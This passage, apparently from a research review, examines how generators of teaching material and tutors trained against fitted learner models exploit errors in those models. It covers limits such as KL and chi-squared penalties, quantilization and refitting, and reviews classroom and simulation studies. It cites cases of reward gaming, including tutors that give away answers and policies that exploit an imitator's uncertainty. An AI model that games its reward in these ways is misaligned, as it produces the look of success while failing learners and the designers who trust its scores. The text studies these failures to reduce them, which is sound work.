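In 2014, Khajah and colleagues simulated vocabulary learning with two memory models, ACT-R and MCM, and found that a simpler rule could do nearly as well as the best possible schedule under both. The rule always selects the item whose predicted chance of recall is closest to a fixed threshold. Lindsey and colleagues relied on this result when they chose a similar rule for a vocabulary study with real students, where it beat both a schedule that spaced out the units and one that taught them in blocks. The rule's simplicity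 may matter as much as the test on a second model, because it leaves few ways to exploit the details of either model.

### A gain that every model predicted

Doroudi and colleagues then used the matrix to choose a policy for a new experiment, a much harder test because the students had not yet been taught. Their fractions tutor could choose among 155 activities for fourth and fifth graders, far too many for the importance sampling that Mandel and colleagues used with six sets of game levels. They had records from more than 1,000 students who had received activities in a partly random order, and from over 300 students in the first experiment. They fitted the same student models separately to each dataset because the students and teaching policies differed.

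The policy to beat gave only one type of problem, the standard practice problems found in many tutoring programs, and cycled through three topics. In the first experiment, its students completed around 48 problems on average, compared with 28 or fewer under the other policies. The researchers suspected that speed explained its success, so they tried giving students the quickest problems first. Many of the models predicted an improvement, but some did not.

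They then added a rule that skipped a problem if the student had probably mastered every skill in it (a probability of at least 0.9 under Bayesian knowledge tracing). The predicted results improved considerably, even under some models that had been unfavorable to the first version. On a 16-point final test, the models predicted a gain of between 0.31 and 2.23 points over the existing policy, and most predicted at least one point.

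The trial had 220 students. Those with the new policy averaged 7.97 points on the final test, and those with the existing policy averaged 8.12. The new-policy group had started slightly lower and improved slightly more, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference was not significant. The 0.23-point advantage was also smaller than the lowest prediction.

The researchers gave two explanations. First, the new students differed from those in the earlier data. A later analysis found that the predicted advantage was much smaller for students from one school district. Second, the new policy changed the order of the problems, which changed how long they took. The models drew the time for each problem from earlier records, in which students had typically reached the quick problems after plenty of practice. The new policy ordered problems by speed, so students met these problems at the start,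 with less practice, and took much longer over them.

The second explanation describes an error that the models shared. They represented learning differently, but they all made the same assumption about time, and the new policy depended on it. In the formula for averaged errors, this mistake belongs to the term that doesn't shrink as k grows. Ten more models that shared this assumption would have predicted the same unrealistic speed, but one model that treated time differently might have exposed the problem.

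The researchers had also revised a policy that the models disagreed about and kept the version with the better predicted results. Because of the optimizer's curse, this choice made some overestimation likely even without a mistaken assumption.

### Using disagreement to choose what to test on people

When models make different predictions about an artifact, testing it on people can show which of them is wrong. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) used this approach to find which image-recognition networks best predict what people see. Most of the networks classify ordinary pictures almost perfectly, so those pictures can't show which network is the best predictor. The researchers instead started from random noise and changed it step by step until two networks confidently classified it as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3.

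For networks A and B, the score of an image x is

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being in the image, and so on. The score is high only if all four quantities are high, so each network has to accept its own digit and reject the other's. People can't agree with both networks, which means that any human answer counts against at least one. If people see no digit at all, it counts against both.

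In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images, 20 for each pair among nine networks, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The network that best predicted their judgments had learned what each digit looks like, not only how to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than the networks trained only to tell digits apart. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small photographs of objects, the best predictor was again a network that had learned about the images themselves as well as their labels. In both experiments, other people's answers predicted a person's judgments better than any network did.

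A designer of practice sheets could choose pairs of sheets in the same way. For sheets x and y, the quantity to maximize is the difference between the two models' predictions about which sheet is better, and by how much:

|[S_A(x) − S_A(y)] − [S_B(x) − S_B(y)]|

In the matrix above, the model without forgetting predicts that the 40-word plan will beat the 20-word plan by 12.7 words, while the three-state model predicts that it will lose by 0.8. Because these predictions differ by 13.5 words, a trial with fewer than ten learners per group could usually tell them apart if scores have a standard deviation of 8 words. If the predictions differed by only one word, the trial would need about 1,000 learners per group.

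This method has limits when applied to learning materials. Looking at a strange image takes a few seconds, but a learner may spend an hour on a practice sheet and a week waiting for the test, so the designer should consider only pairs in which both sheets are reasonable to use. The ordinary digits also show that a model can do better on controversial cases and still do worse on typical ones. The models also need to be different enough to make different predictions where the comparison is useful. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving had poor results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

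A designer can't use disagreement between the models to find sheets that all of them overrate, and a search against the combined score is most likely to produce sheets of that kind. If a trial has room for ten sheets, the designer could test the five on which the models disagree most and five others with the highest combined scores.

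## Limiting how far the generator may search

An error that every learner model shares does no harm if the search never reaches the sheets it affects. Weaker or narrower optimization therefore reduces exploitation even if the learner model stays the same. A designer can penalize the generator for moving away from a trusted generator, stop training early, choose at random among the better sheets, or remove some of the generator's options.

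### A penalty on divergence

The usual limit in RL is a penalty on KL divergence from a trusted generator, such as a language model fine-tuned on teachers' worksheets. If the trusted generator writes sheet x with probability π₀(x) and the optimized one writes it with probability π(x), the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

and training maximizes

E[S(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the average is over the optimized generator's sheets and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the generator that does this best:

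π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(S(x)/β)

Training thus multiplies each of the trusted generator's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If β is 4 words and one sheet scores 8 words more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about seven.

The penalty works badly against the rare fault in the earlier example, where one sheet in a thousand scores a perfect 40 but teaches only the average 20 words. With β at 4 words, about 10% of the sheets are faulty and learners recall 20.9 words on average. With β at 2, 89% are faulty and learners recall 20.2. No value of β raises average recall above 21 words, although picking the best of 100 sheets raises it to 23.2. The penalized generator has the highest average score possible for its divergence, and writing more faulty sheets raises that average with the least divergence.

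Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors give the scores a heavy tail, a generator can reach any average score while its divergence stays close to zero and its true value is no better than before. It only has to produce extremely overrated outputs a tiny fraction of the time. This cannot happen when the score is capped at 40 words.

### Which divergence to penalize

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different penalty, based on chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the optimized generator's sheets. A sheet that becomes 1,000 times as likely enters the average as 6.9 under KL divergence but as 999 under χ², so χ² penalizes heavy reliance on rare sheets much more.

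Their argument starts from the correlation r between the proxy score and the true reward under the trusted policy. In the notation used here, they proved that

ΔU/σ_U ≥ (1/r) [ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where ΔU and ΔS are the average changes in real uptake and score, and σ_U and σ_S are their standard deviations among the trusted generator's sheets. For the practice sheets without the fault, r is 0.71 and σ_U is 2 words. If the designer picks at random from the higher-scoring half, each of those sheets becomes twice as likely, so χ² is 1. The formula then guarantees a gain of 0.26 words, and the real gain is 1.1. Picking from the top tenth raises χ² to 9, and the formula guarantees only that learners lose no more than about one word, when in fact they gain 2.5. The guarantee is this cautious because it has to hold for every possible pattern of errors with the same correlation.

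The usual KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in each situation, but small changes in those choices can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action. The two penalties are equivalent for a worksheet written in one go, but they can differ for a tutor that holds a conversation, because a slightly stronger hint at every turn may leave the student with nothing to work out.

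They tested the penalties in five settings, and the table shows three of them. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty blocked highway on-ramps to keep the main road moving. For the chat assistant, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the first two columns are in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose control | Traffic | Chat assistant |
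|---|---|---|---|
| No training (trusted policy) | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL, on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ², on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| χ², on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | same as above |

Each of these penalties prevented the collapse. In glucose control, only the penalties that took account of situations improved on the trusted policy. The evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker, because the gap between them for the chat assistant is smaller than the variation between KL training runs. The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer of teaching material would need results from learners to find that strength.

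### Stopping early

A designer can instead stop the search before real uptake falls. The proxy score may keep rising after that point, so the designer has to use tests with people to decide when to stop. Since each test takes a week, it is quicker to save copies of the generator at several points in training, test sheets from all of them at the same time on separate groups of learners, and keep the best copy.

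The designer doesn't have to find the exact peak. In the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, the gain is a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence. Stopping 20% before or after the peak on that scale loses only 4% of the maximum gain (0.2² = 0.04). If searching 100 sheets is ideal, searching anywhere from about 27 to 490 keeps at least 96% of the gain. But the formula describes reward models, and a rare fault can make the gain fall more steeply.

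With 50 learners per copy and a standard deviation of 8 words, each average has a standard error of 1.1 words. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse but not to distinguish two neighboring copies. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best copy also needs to be tested again on new learners.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which ranks a trusted generator's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm that the score leaves out is at most 1/q times that of the trusted generator. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a limit of 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

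The table applies the method to the practice sheets with the rare fault.

| Picked at random from | Faulty sheets | Words predicted | Words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 40.0 | 20.0 |

With q at 1%, this method produces about as many faulty sheets as the KL penalty did with β at 4 words, but learners gain 3.4 words instead of 0.9. A sheet that scores a perfect 40 is no more likely to be chosen than any other sheet in the top 1%, so most of the chosen sheets are ordinary good ones. The results also don't depend on how many sheets the generator writes, whereas the best of 10,000 would almost certainly be faulty. But q has to be well above the fault's frequency, and the designer usually doesn't know that frequency.

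Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. Suppose the model overrates the trusted generator's sheets by k words on average. Real uptake is then at least the average score of the selected sheets minus k/q, if the model never underrates a sheet. The guarantee fails if the model can underrate some sheets without limit, because those underestimates can cancel out large overestimates in the average.

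Carey also tested the method on three simulated control tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a policy trained to maximize this reward fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing policy on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only on the robot task, when they imitated the top 1%. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

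A tutor needs to apply the method to whole conversations. If it picks each of 16 replies from the top 10%, a particular conversation can become up to 10¹⁶ times as likely, and a limit that loose is useless. Picking from the top 10% of whole conversations restores the factor of 10, but the designer then has to generate many of them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that the benefit is small for the number of samples required, because picking from the top fraction q takes samples in proportion to 1/q, while the amount of optimization grows only as the logarithm of 1/q.

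### Exploits that the trusted generator already produces

These limits work only if the trusted generator rarely produces the exploit. Before training, the math tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used gave away the answer in 29.3% of conversations. A tutor that did so every time, but otherwise behaved the same, would have a KL divergence of only log(1/0.293) = 1.23 from the untrained one, which is less than picking the best of ten conversations produces. Quantilization at 10% would not help either, because conversations that give away the answer could fill the whole top tenth.

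Training the trusted generator to imitate good teachers doesn't fully solve the problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to an imitator and still be far from the people being imitated. Suppose teachers never print the translation next to the question, but the imitator does so on one sheet in a thousand because it can't rule out that a teacher would. A generator identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the teachers. RL can then make those sheets much more common.

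Cohen and colleagues expect this to happen most in unfamiliar situations, where a good imitator must be uncertain about what people would do. When they trained a language model with RL and a KL penalty, it exploited this uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that requests help when its uncertainty is high, but no practical version exists yet. A designer who already knows about an exploit can remove it from the trusted generator's training data or forbid it.

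### Fewer choices

The generator cannot choose a forbidden option, however high the learner model would have scored it. In the earlier example of repeated words, learners would recall 22 words if the generator chose 12 repetitions. If the designer caps repetitions at six, the most that the records covered, the generator chooses six and learners recall 25. The best choice was eight repetitions, at 26 words, so with the cap learners recall one word fewer than the best result, and without it they recall four fewer.

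Theories of learning can suggest which options to keep. Beginners tend to learn more from worked examples, while more advanced students tend to learn more from solving problems. A program that chooses freely between the two for each of 12 exercises has 4,096 possible sequences, but only 13 if it must give worked examples first and then switch to problems. The learner model then only has to predict when to switch.

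The 2019 review of instructional sequencing found that RL had been most successful where ideas from psychology and the learning sciences constrained it. The successful studies often involved either simple learning tasks, such as separate vocabulary items or an artificial concept in a laboratory, or a choice between only two or three types of activity. The review can't separate the effect of the constraints from that of other favorable conditions.

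### Imitation and reward in a classroom

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared three policies with 104 undergraduates who used a probability tutor for homework. On most problems, the student could solve the problem alone, study a worked example, or solve it with the tutor. Two of the policies let the student choose first and overrode choices that conflicted with the policy.

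- **Imitation.** This policy learned from the choices of 244 earlier students, giving more weight to those who had learned more. A student one standard deviation above the average gain counted about 20 times as much as one the same distance below it.
- **Reward.** This policy learned from the records of 2,716 students and aimed to maximize learning gain. It already included a limit, a penalty on high value estimates for choices that were rare in the records.
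- **Baseline.** Experts had designed the three activity types, but the program assigned them at random.

Islam excluded students with perfect pretest scores, which left only 16 in the baseline group, and then added 11 students from the previous year's course. Normalized gain in the table is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible.

| Policy | Students analyzed | Posttest score | Normalized gain | Time in tutor | Choices overridden |
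|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 26 | 0.908 | 0.685 | 91 min | 28.2% |
| Reward | 27 | 0.842 | 0.485 | 67 min | 66.7% |
| Baseline | 27 | 0.846 | 0.331 | 86 min | – |

Learning did not differ significantly across the three groups in overall tests. In planned one-sided comparisons, imitation did significantly better than the baseline on four of five measures, but better than the reward policy on only one, the posttest adjusted for pretest scores (p = 0.048). That result would not be significant in a two-sided test. Islam calls the evidence for imitation over the reward policy "suggestive rather than conclusive."

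The reward policy steered students toward worked examples, which made up 77% of the activities they received, and never assigned joint problem solving. This could mean the policy exploited an error in the learner model, but the study can't confirm it. The policies also differed in their training data and in how often they overrode students, and students in the imitation group practiced for much longer. Both policies had limits, so the study doesn't measure the effect of adding one.

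### Good artifacts that a limit blocks

A limit based on past artifacts restricts new ways to teach as well as new exploits. Under a KL penalty, a sheet that the trusted generator never writes stays at probability zero, whatever its score. With β at 2 words, even a sheet that the generator writes once in a million times would have to score about 28 words above average to make up half the output. The average is 20 words and the maximum is 40, so no sheet can score more than 20 above average.

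Limiting the search gives up little if the designer only wants a better version of a familiar worksheet, but much more if the designer wants a new kind of game or explanation. RaCaS, the winning program in the competition to steer people's choices, used regular patterns of rewards that a generator held close to random schedules would almost never produce. A designer who wants novelty can loosen the limit for artifacts that will go through a trial first and keep it tight for those that go straight to learners.

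## Refitting the learner model to people as the artifacts change

Limiting the search keeps the generator close to sheets that learners have already used. A designer who wants it to go further can instead test some of the new sheets on people and refit the learner model with the results.

Fitting the model once at the start can't cover the sheets the search will reach, because nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be. A single refit may not be enough either, because the generator then moves toward whatever the new model overrates and soon writes sheets that the new records don't cover.

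### The recalibration loop

Recalibration alternates between training the generator and testing its sheets:

1. **Generate.** Train the generator against the current learner model for a limited number of steps.
2. **Sample.** Choose several of its highest-scoring sheets, and several more at random from everything it now writes.
3. **Test.** Randomly assign new learners to these sheets and test them a week later.
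4. **Refit.** Compare the results with the model's predictions, add them to the old records, and fit the model again.
5. **Resume.** Go back to step 1 with the refitted model.

The learners in step 3 influence the model, so the final trial still needs people from outside the loop.

Testing the high-scoring sheets on people shows which errors the search is exploiting. Because of the optimizer's curse, these sheets would do somewhat worse than predicted even if the model had no unusual fault. Testing random sheets shows how far the model overrates the generator's ordinary output, and it adds a wider range of sheets to the data for the refit.

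In the earlier example of repeated words, a straight line fitted to records of two to six repetitions predicted that learners would recall 13.5 + 2k words after k repetitions. If a sheet has room for at most 12 repetitions, the generator chooses 12, for which the line predicts 37.5 words. Suppose the designer tests that sheet and a random one with nine repetitions, giving each to as many learners as the earlier records had for each number of repetitions. Learners recall an average of 22 words with the generator's sheet and 25.75 with the random one.

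Refitting the straight line to all seven groups gives 19.3 + 0.49k, which lowers the prediction for 12 repetitions to 25.2 words. That removes most of the inflation, but the line still rises with k, so the generator produces the same sheet again. If the refitted model includes a k² term, it recovers the true curve, 10 + 4k − 0.25k², and the generator switches to eight repetitions, which yields 26 words. Real results would be noisier and the estimated peak less exact, but anything from six to ten repetitions yields within one word of the maximum.

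New data therefore correct the generator's choice only if the model can represent what went wrong. Adjusting only the score has the same weakness as the straight line. A rule that turns every 36 into a 25 and every 30 into a 23 makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't change the ranking.

### Reweighting old records

A designer who can't afford new tests can still refit the model to the most relevant old records. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, developed this approach for designing proteins and materials, where a predictive model (the "oracle") replaces laboratory measurements. Each time the search moves, their method refits the oracle by choosing the parameters β that maximize

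(1/n) Σ wᵢ log p_β(yᵢ | xᵢ), with wᵢ = π(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an old design and yᵢ is its measured result. The wᵢ are importance-sampling weights, where π is the search's current distribution of designs and p₀ is the distribution the records came from.

The method aims to reduce what Fannjiang and Listgarten call the oracle gap, the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities that a design meets its goal. They proved that if the true and predicted distributions of results differ by an average KL divergence of at most ε, the gap is at most √(ε/2). If ε is 0.02, for example, the predicted chance that a sheet teaches 30 words would be off by at most ten percentage points on average. They say it is not yet clear how to estimate the gap in practice.

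Suppose the designer has 500 old records, 100 for each number of repetitions from two to six, and that within this range the generator now produces sheets with each number of repetitions twice as often as sheets with one fewer. The weights are then proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Refitting the straight line with these weights lowers the prediction for 12 repetitions only from 37.5 to 35.7 words. Reweighting can't reveal a drop that lies entirely outside the range of the records. If the generator wrote only sheets with 12 repetitions, every old record would have a weight of zero.

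Uneven weights also waste data. The effective sample size is

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is about 282 here, so the 500 records are worth about as much as 282 equally weighted ones. Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces this loss but also weakens the correction.

Fannjiang and Listgarten tested the method on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. They treated a model fitted to 21,263 known materials as the truth and gave the oracle simulated data resembling the materials with lower critical temperatures. They then searched for materials with higher critical temperatures using six methods. In all six, reweighting raised the median true critical temperature of the designs the oracle rated highest. The table shows results for three of the methods, in kelvins. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the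 oracle's predictions and the simulated truth for those designs.

| Search method | Median, fixed oracle | Median, reweighted | Error, fixed oracle | Error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS, which stays near the data | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

None of the materials in the table were actually made. In the second row, the designs improved even though the oracle became less accurate about them, which is another reason not to choose a learner model by accuracy alone. In the third row, reweighting reduced an extremely large error by almost two-thirds, but the remaining error was still extremely large.

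### When to refit

Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest not refitting by reweighting when the effective sample size falls too low for the model in use. For a designer with access to learners, that would be a good time to collect new results.

The designer can also refit when the model's error, as measured on people, changes. If the designer tests 50 learners on the generator's current sheets in each round, and their scores vary as much as before, the average error has to change by about three words between two rounds to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller change could still matter, so a designer who expects many rounds might do better to refit on a fixed schedule.

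Changes in the learners, as well as in the sheets, can make the model's error grow. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) trained a tutor while they were still recruiting children. They added new recruitment sources during training, and the children's starting scores varied considerably over time. The researchers suspect this is partly why the tutor had not settled on a policy by the end.

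The designer can separate the two causes by including one unchanged sheet in every round. Suppose learners in the first round recalled 20 words from that sheet and new learners in the fourth recalled 17. The fourth-round learners also recalled 21 words from a new sheet, for which the model had predicted 27. If these learners would recall three fewer words than the first group on either sheet, that difference explains three words of the six-word error, and the model's misjudgment of the new sheet explains the other three.

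### Chat assistants trained with fitted and role-playing users

Suh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fitting a simulator to people improves what a designer trains with it. Their main assistants all started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, and each practiced with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to role-play a person. Another was the same 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots. The reward for each practice conversation was the average of scores from two other language models.

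Then 283 people worked on writing tasks such as blog posts. Each person chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fitted user vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
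| Trained with fitted user vs. trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Only conversations with the fitted user began with a real person's opening message, so the two simulated users differed in more than their fitting. Suh and colleagues separated these factors on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and then replacing the role-player with the fitted user raised it to 68.4%. The real openings seem to explain some of the benefit but not most of it.

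Larger simulators helped only when they were fitted to people. An assistant trained with a role-player that also had personality descriptions had a win rate of 61.3% over the untrained assistant. Replacing the role-player's underlying model with a newer one of the same size gave 60.0%, and using one with 32 billion parameters gave 63.3%. Neither change was significant. Simulators fitted to people gave 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger fitted model imitates real users more closely.

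They also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not practiced with. Scores are out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| User fitted to a later dataset | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Because the two trained assistants look equally good with the role-player but very different with the fitted users, Suh and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. The scores in the table rank the two trained assistants as people did. But they also show a 12-point gain with both fitted users for the assistant trained with the role-player, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one no more often than chance. The scores used the same reward as training, so an assistant that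 had learned to score well with those judges would keep its advantage with any simulated user.

The simulator in the last row learned from conversations with other chatbots in a different period. The assistant trained with the original fitted user still did best there, which is mildly reassuring about drift.

Suh and colleagues kept each simulator frozen during training. They warn that a changing assistant can steer conversations toward situations missing from the simulator's data, where the simulator starts to respond unrealistically. They propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained to look only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a clarifying question helps later. They also propose retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant.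 Apart from starting simulations with real opening messages, they tested neither proposal.

### A chess tutor trained with a fitted student

Yang and colleagues fitted their simulated students in two stages, because most students leave too few records to train a model. In chess, they first trained one simulator on 100,000 records pooled from 100 players, then specialized a copy for each of 30 players using 1,000 of that player's records. When they replaced the pooled records with one player's records repeated 100 times, fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.46 and responsiveness from 0.90 to 0.83, so the variety of players mattered. They used the same two stages for learners of English, with 73 records each, and for math students, with 153.

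| Measure | Simulator | Chess | English writing | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Fidelity | Fitted | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Responsiveness | GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Responsiveness | Fitted | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The fidelity scores are less impressive than they look. In chess, the fitted simulators received a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human moves, but GPT-5.4 did not. Maia2's own score of 0.45 is therefore a fairer baseline than 0.23. In math, fidelity is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the simulator picks the student's answer. Students answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, so a program that always picked the correct answer would score 0.71, higher than the fitted simulator.

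Responsiveness has a more basic problem, because in the simulators' training examples, as in the test, guidance always leads to the correct answer. In chess and math, a language model wrote the guidance, and no record exists of what the player or student would have done after reading it. A chess simulator trained without such examples scored 0.17 on responsiveness. When they made up only 2.5% of its training data, it scored 0.83, probably because following advice is easy for a language model to learn. Yang and colleagues argue that the correct answer is the right target for training a tutor, and they leave the comparison with real students' responses to future studies. Until then, the simulators are fitted only to people's mistakes before guidance, while the tutor's reward depends on what happens after it.

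The simulator also responded better to more direct help. In chess, it found the correct move 99.6% of the time when given an explanation of the mistake and the correction, and 76.5% of the time when given only leading questions. A tutor rewarded only for the next move would do best by explaining the correction, much like the math tutors that gave away the answer.

The winning reward discourages this and other faults with two small scoring heads that Yang and colleagues trained. These classifiers read the simulator's internal activity while it processes the tutor's explanation. One estimates the probability p that the explanation is in the preferred style, here leading questions, and multiplies the reward by exp(−2(1 − p)), so an explanation clearly in another style keeps only 14% of its reward. The other lowers the reward when the explanation misdescribes the board. If the simulated player's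 new move is worse than the old one, the reward is negative, and multiplying it by a smaller factor for a poor explanation reduces the penalty.

Eight competitive players rated the tutors' guidance on 30 positions, without knowing which tutor had written it. They made 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | Replies without a misleading error | Guidance quality (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
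| Not trained by RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with the fitted student and both heads | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the fitted student came first on every measure, and also among the three raters with the highest chess ratings. But its two largest advantages were on measures that closely match what the two heads trained it to do. Raters counted factual errors, and one head penalized errors about the board. Raters also judged personalization for a student who prefers leading questions, which the other head rewarded. Guidance quality, which neither head targeted as directly, improved much less.

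Yang and colleagues credit the fitted simulator with all of this, since the heads use its internal activity and GPT-5.4 doesn't expose its own. Yet the style head learned to imitate a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and the board head learned partly from a rule-based checker. The researchers could have combined those tools with GPT-5.4's reward, or trained a tutor with the fitted simulator and no heads. Without either comparison, the ratings support the reward as a whole but provide little evidence of how much the fitted simulator contributed. The tutor's training also used the pooled simulator rather than the individual ones, so it didn't test the second stage of fitting. No chess player learned from any of the tutors, so we don't know whether the highest-rated one teaches best.

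### What periodic refitting has yet to prove

Newer work on simulated users also trains one side while holding the other fixed. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator that learns from human conversations and then stays fixed while an agent trains with it. *TRACER* (2026) trains a simulator in conversation with a fixed assistant. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that earlier multi-turn training methods improve the learning algorithm but leave the simulated user unchanged.

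None of these studies compares a generator whose learner model is refitted every few rounds with one whose model stays frozen, so it is unknown whether the errors shrink with each round or only move to other sheets. If a model has ten separate faults and each search finds one, the designer may need ten rounds to remove them, which would take more than two months if each round includes a one-week test.

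Small rounds could also add errors. If 100 learners try ten sheets, each sheet's average has a standard error of about 2.5 words. A flexible model may then treat a lucky result as a real advantage, and the next search will look for more sheets like the lucky one. Keeping the old records helps, because a model fitted only to the newest sheets could lose the evidence against an earlier exploit, and the generator could return to it. Even so, the designer might get better sheets by using all the learners in one large initial fit or saving them for a larger final trial.

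### Learning from students without a proxy

Some designers have left out the learner model and trained directly on students' results. Ruan and colleagues studied a tutor that taught children in grades three to five about volume. When a child typed a message, the tutor chose whether to reply with a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement or a smiley face. The researchers first used a simulator to choose settings such as the size of the network. The tutor then learned from 269 real children, with a reward based mainly on how much they improved from a pretest to a posttest.

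The children improved by an average of 0.84 points on an eight-point test, compared with 0.44 for 70 children who used a version without the story or the tutor. The difference was not significant. Children who started with 0 to 2 points gained about two points with the tutor. A fixed version of the tutor's policy gave a similar result in a second, more diverse group, though only seven low scorers used it. The advantage for low scorers was significant only in the second study, and only before correction for multiple comparisons. Since the control version lacked both the story and the tutor, even a clear advantage would not have shown that RL was responsible.

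A reward measured on real students can also be unsound. This one added up a child's gains on individual test items and ignored the losses. A child who gained one item and lost another by chance would earn a full point without improving overall.

With far more students, direct training worked much better. The system in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* first gave out hints, text passages and other help at random after wrong answers, about 23.8 million times. It then used the records to choose the best option for each question. In a live test of more than 166,000 practice sessions, students' success on the second attempt rose by 4 to 10 percentage points in all six science courses. In biology, the gain predicted from the records was 11.3 points and the live gain was 9.8. The gap is only approximate because the two figures average over students differently, but it is small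 for a policy chosen from over 7,700 options.

Long-term effects were much harder to optimize. About 70% of questions had options that differed detectably in their effect on second attempts, but only 11% had options that differed detectably in their effect on students' estimated ability at the end of the session. Options that looked best in one part of the data often did not look best in another. The system therefore used second-attempt success as the objective unless a question had enough data to justify a broader one. Second-attempt success is still a proxy for learning, and optimizing it can favor the wrong help. On one biology question, students succeeded on the second attempt 77% of the time after a text passage and 69% of the time after a hint. Students who got the hint had slightly higher estimated ability at the end of the session, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody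 tested students after a delay.

Direct training also requires results for every option. The researchers considered only questions with at least 100 results for each kind of help, and experts had written all the help in advance. Testing 1,000 newly generated practice sheets at that rate would take 100,000 learners, most of whom would study from sheets that the designer later discarded. On a platform with enough students, the designer could use a learner model to cut the 1,000 sheets to five, then choose among those five by how many words people remember a week later.
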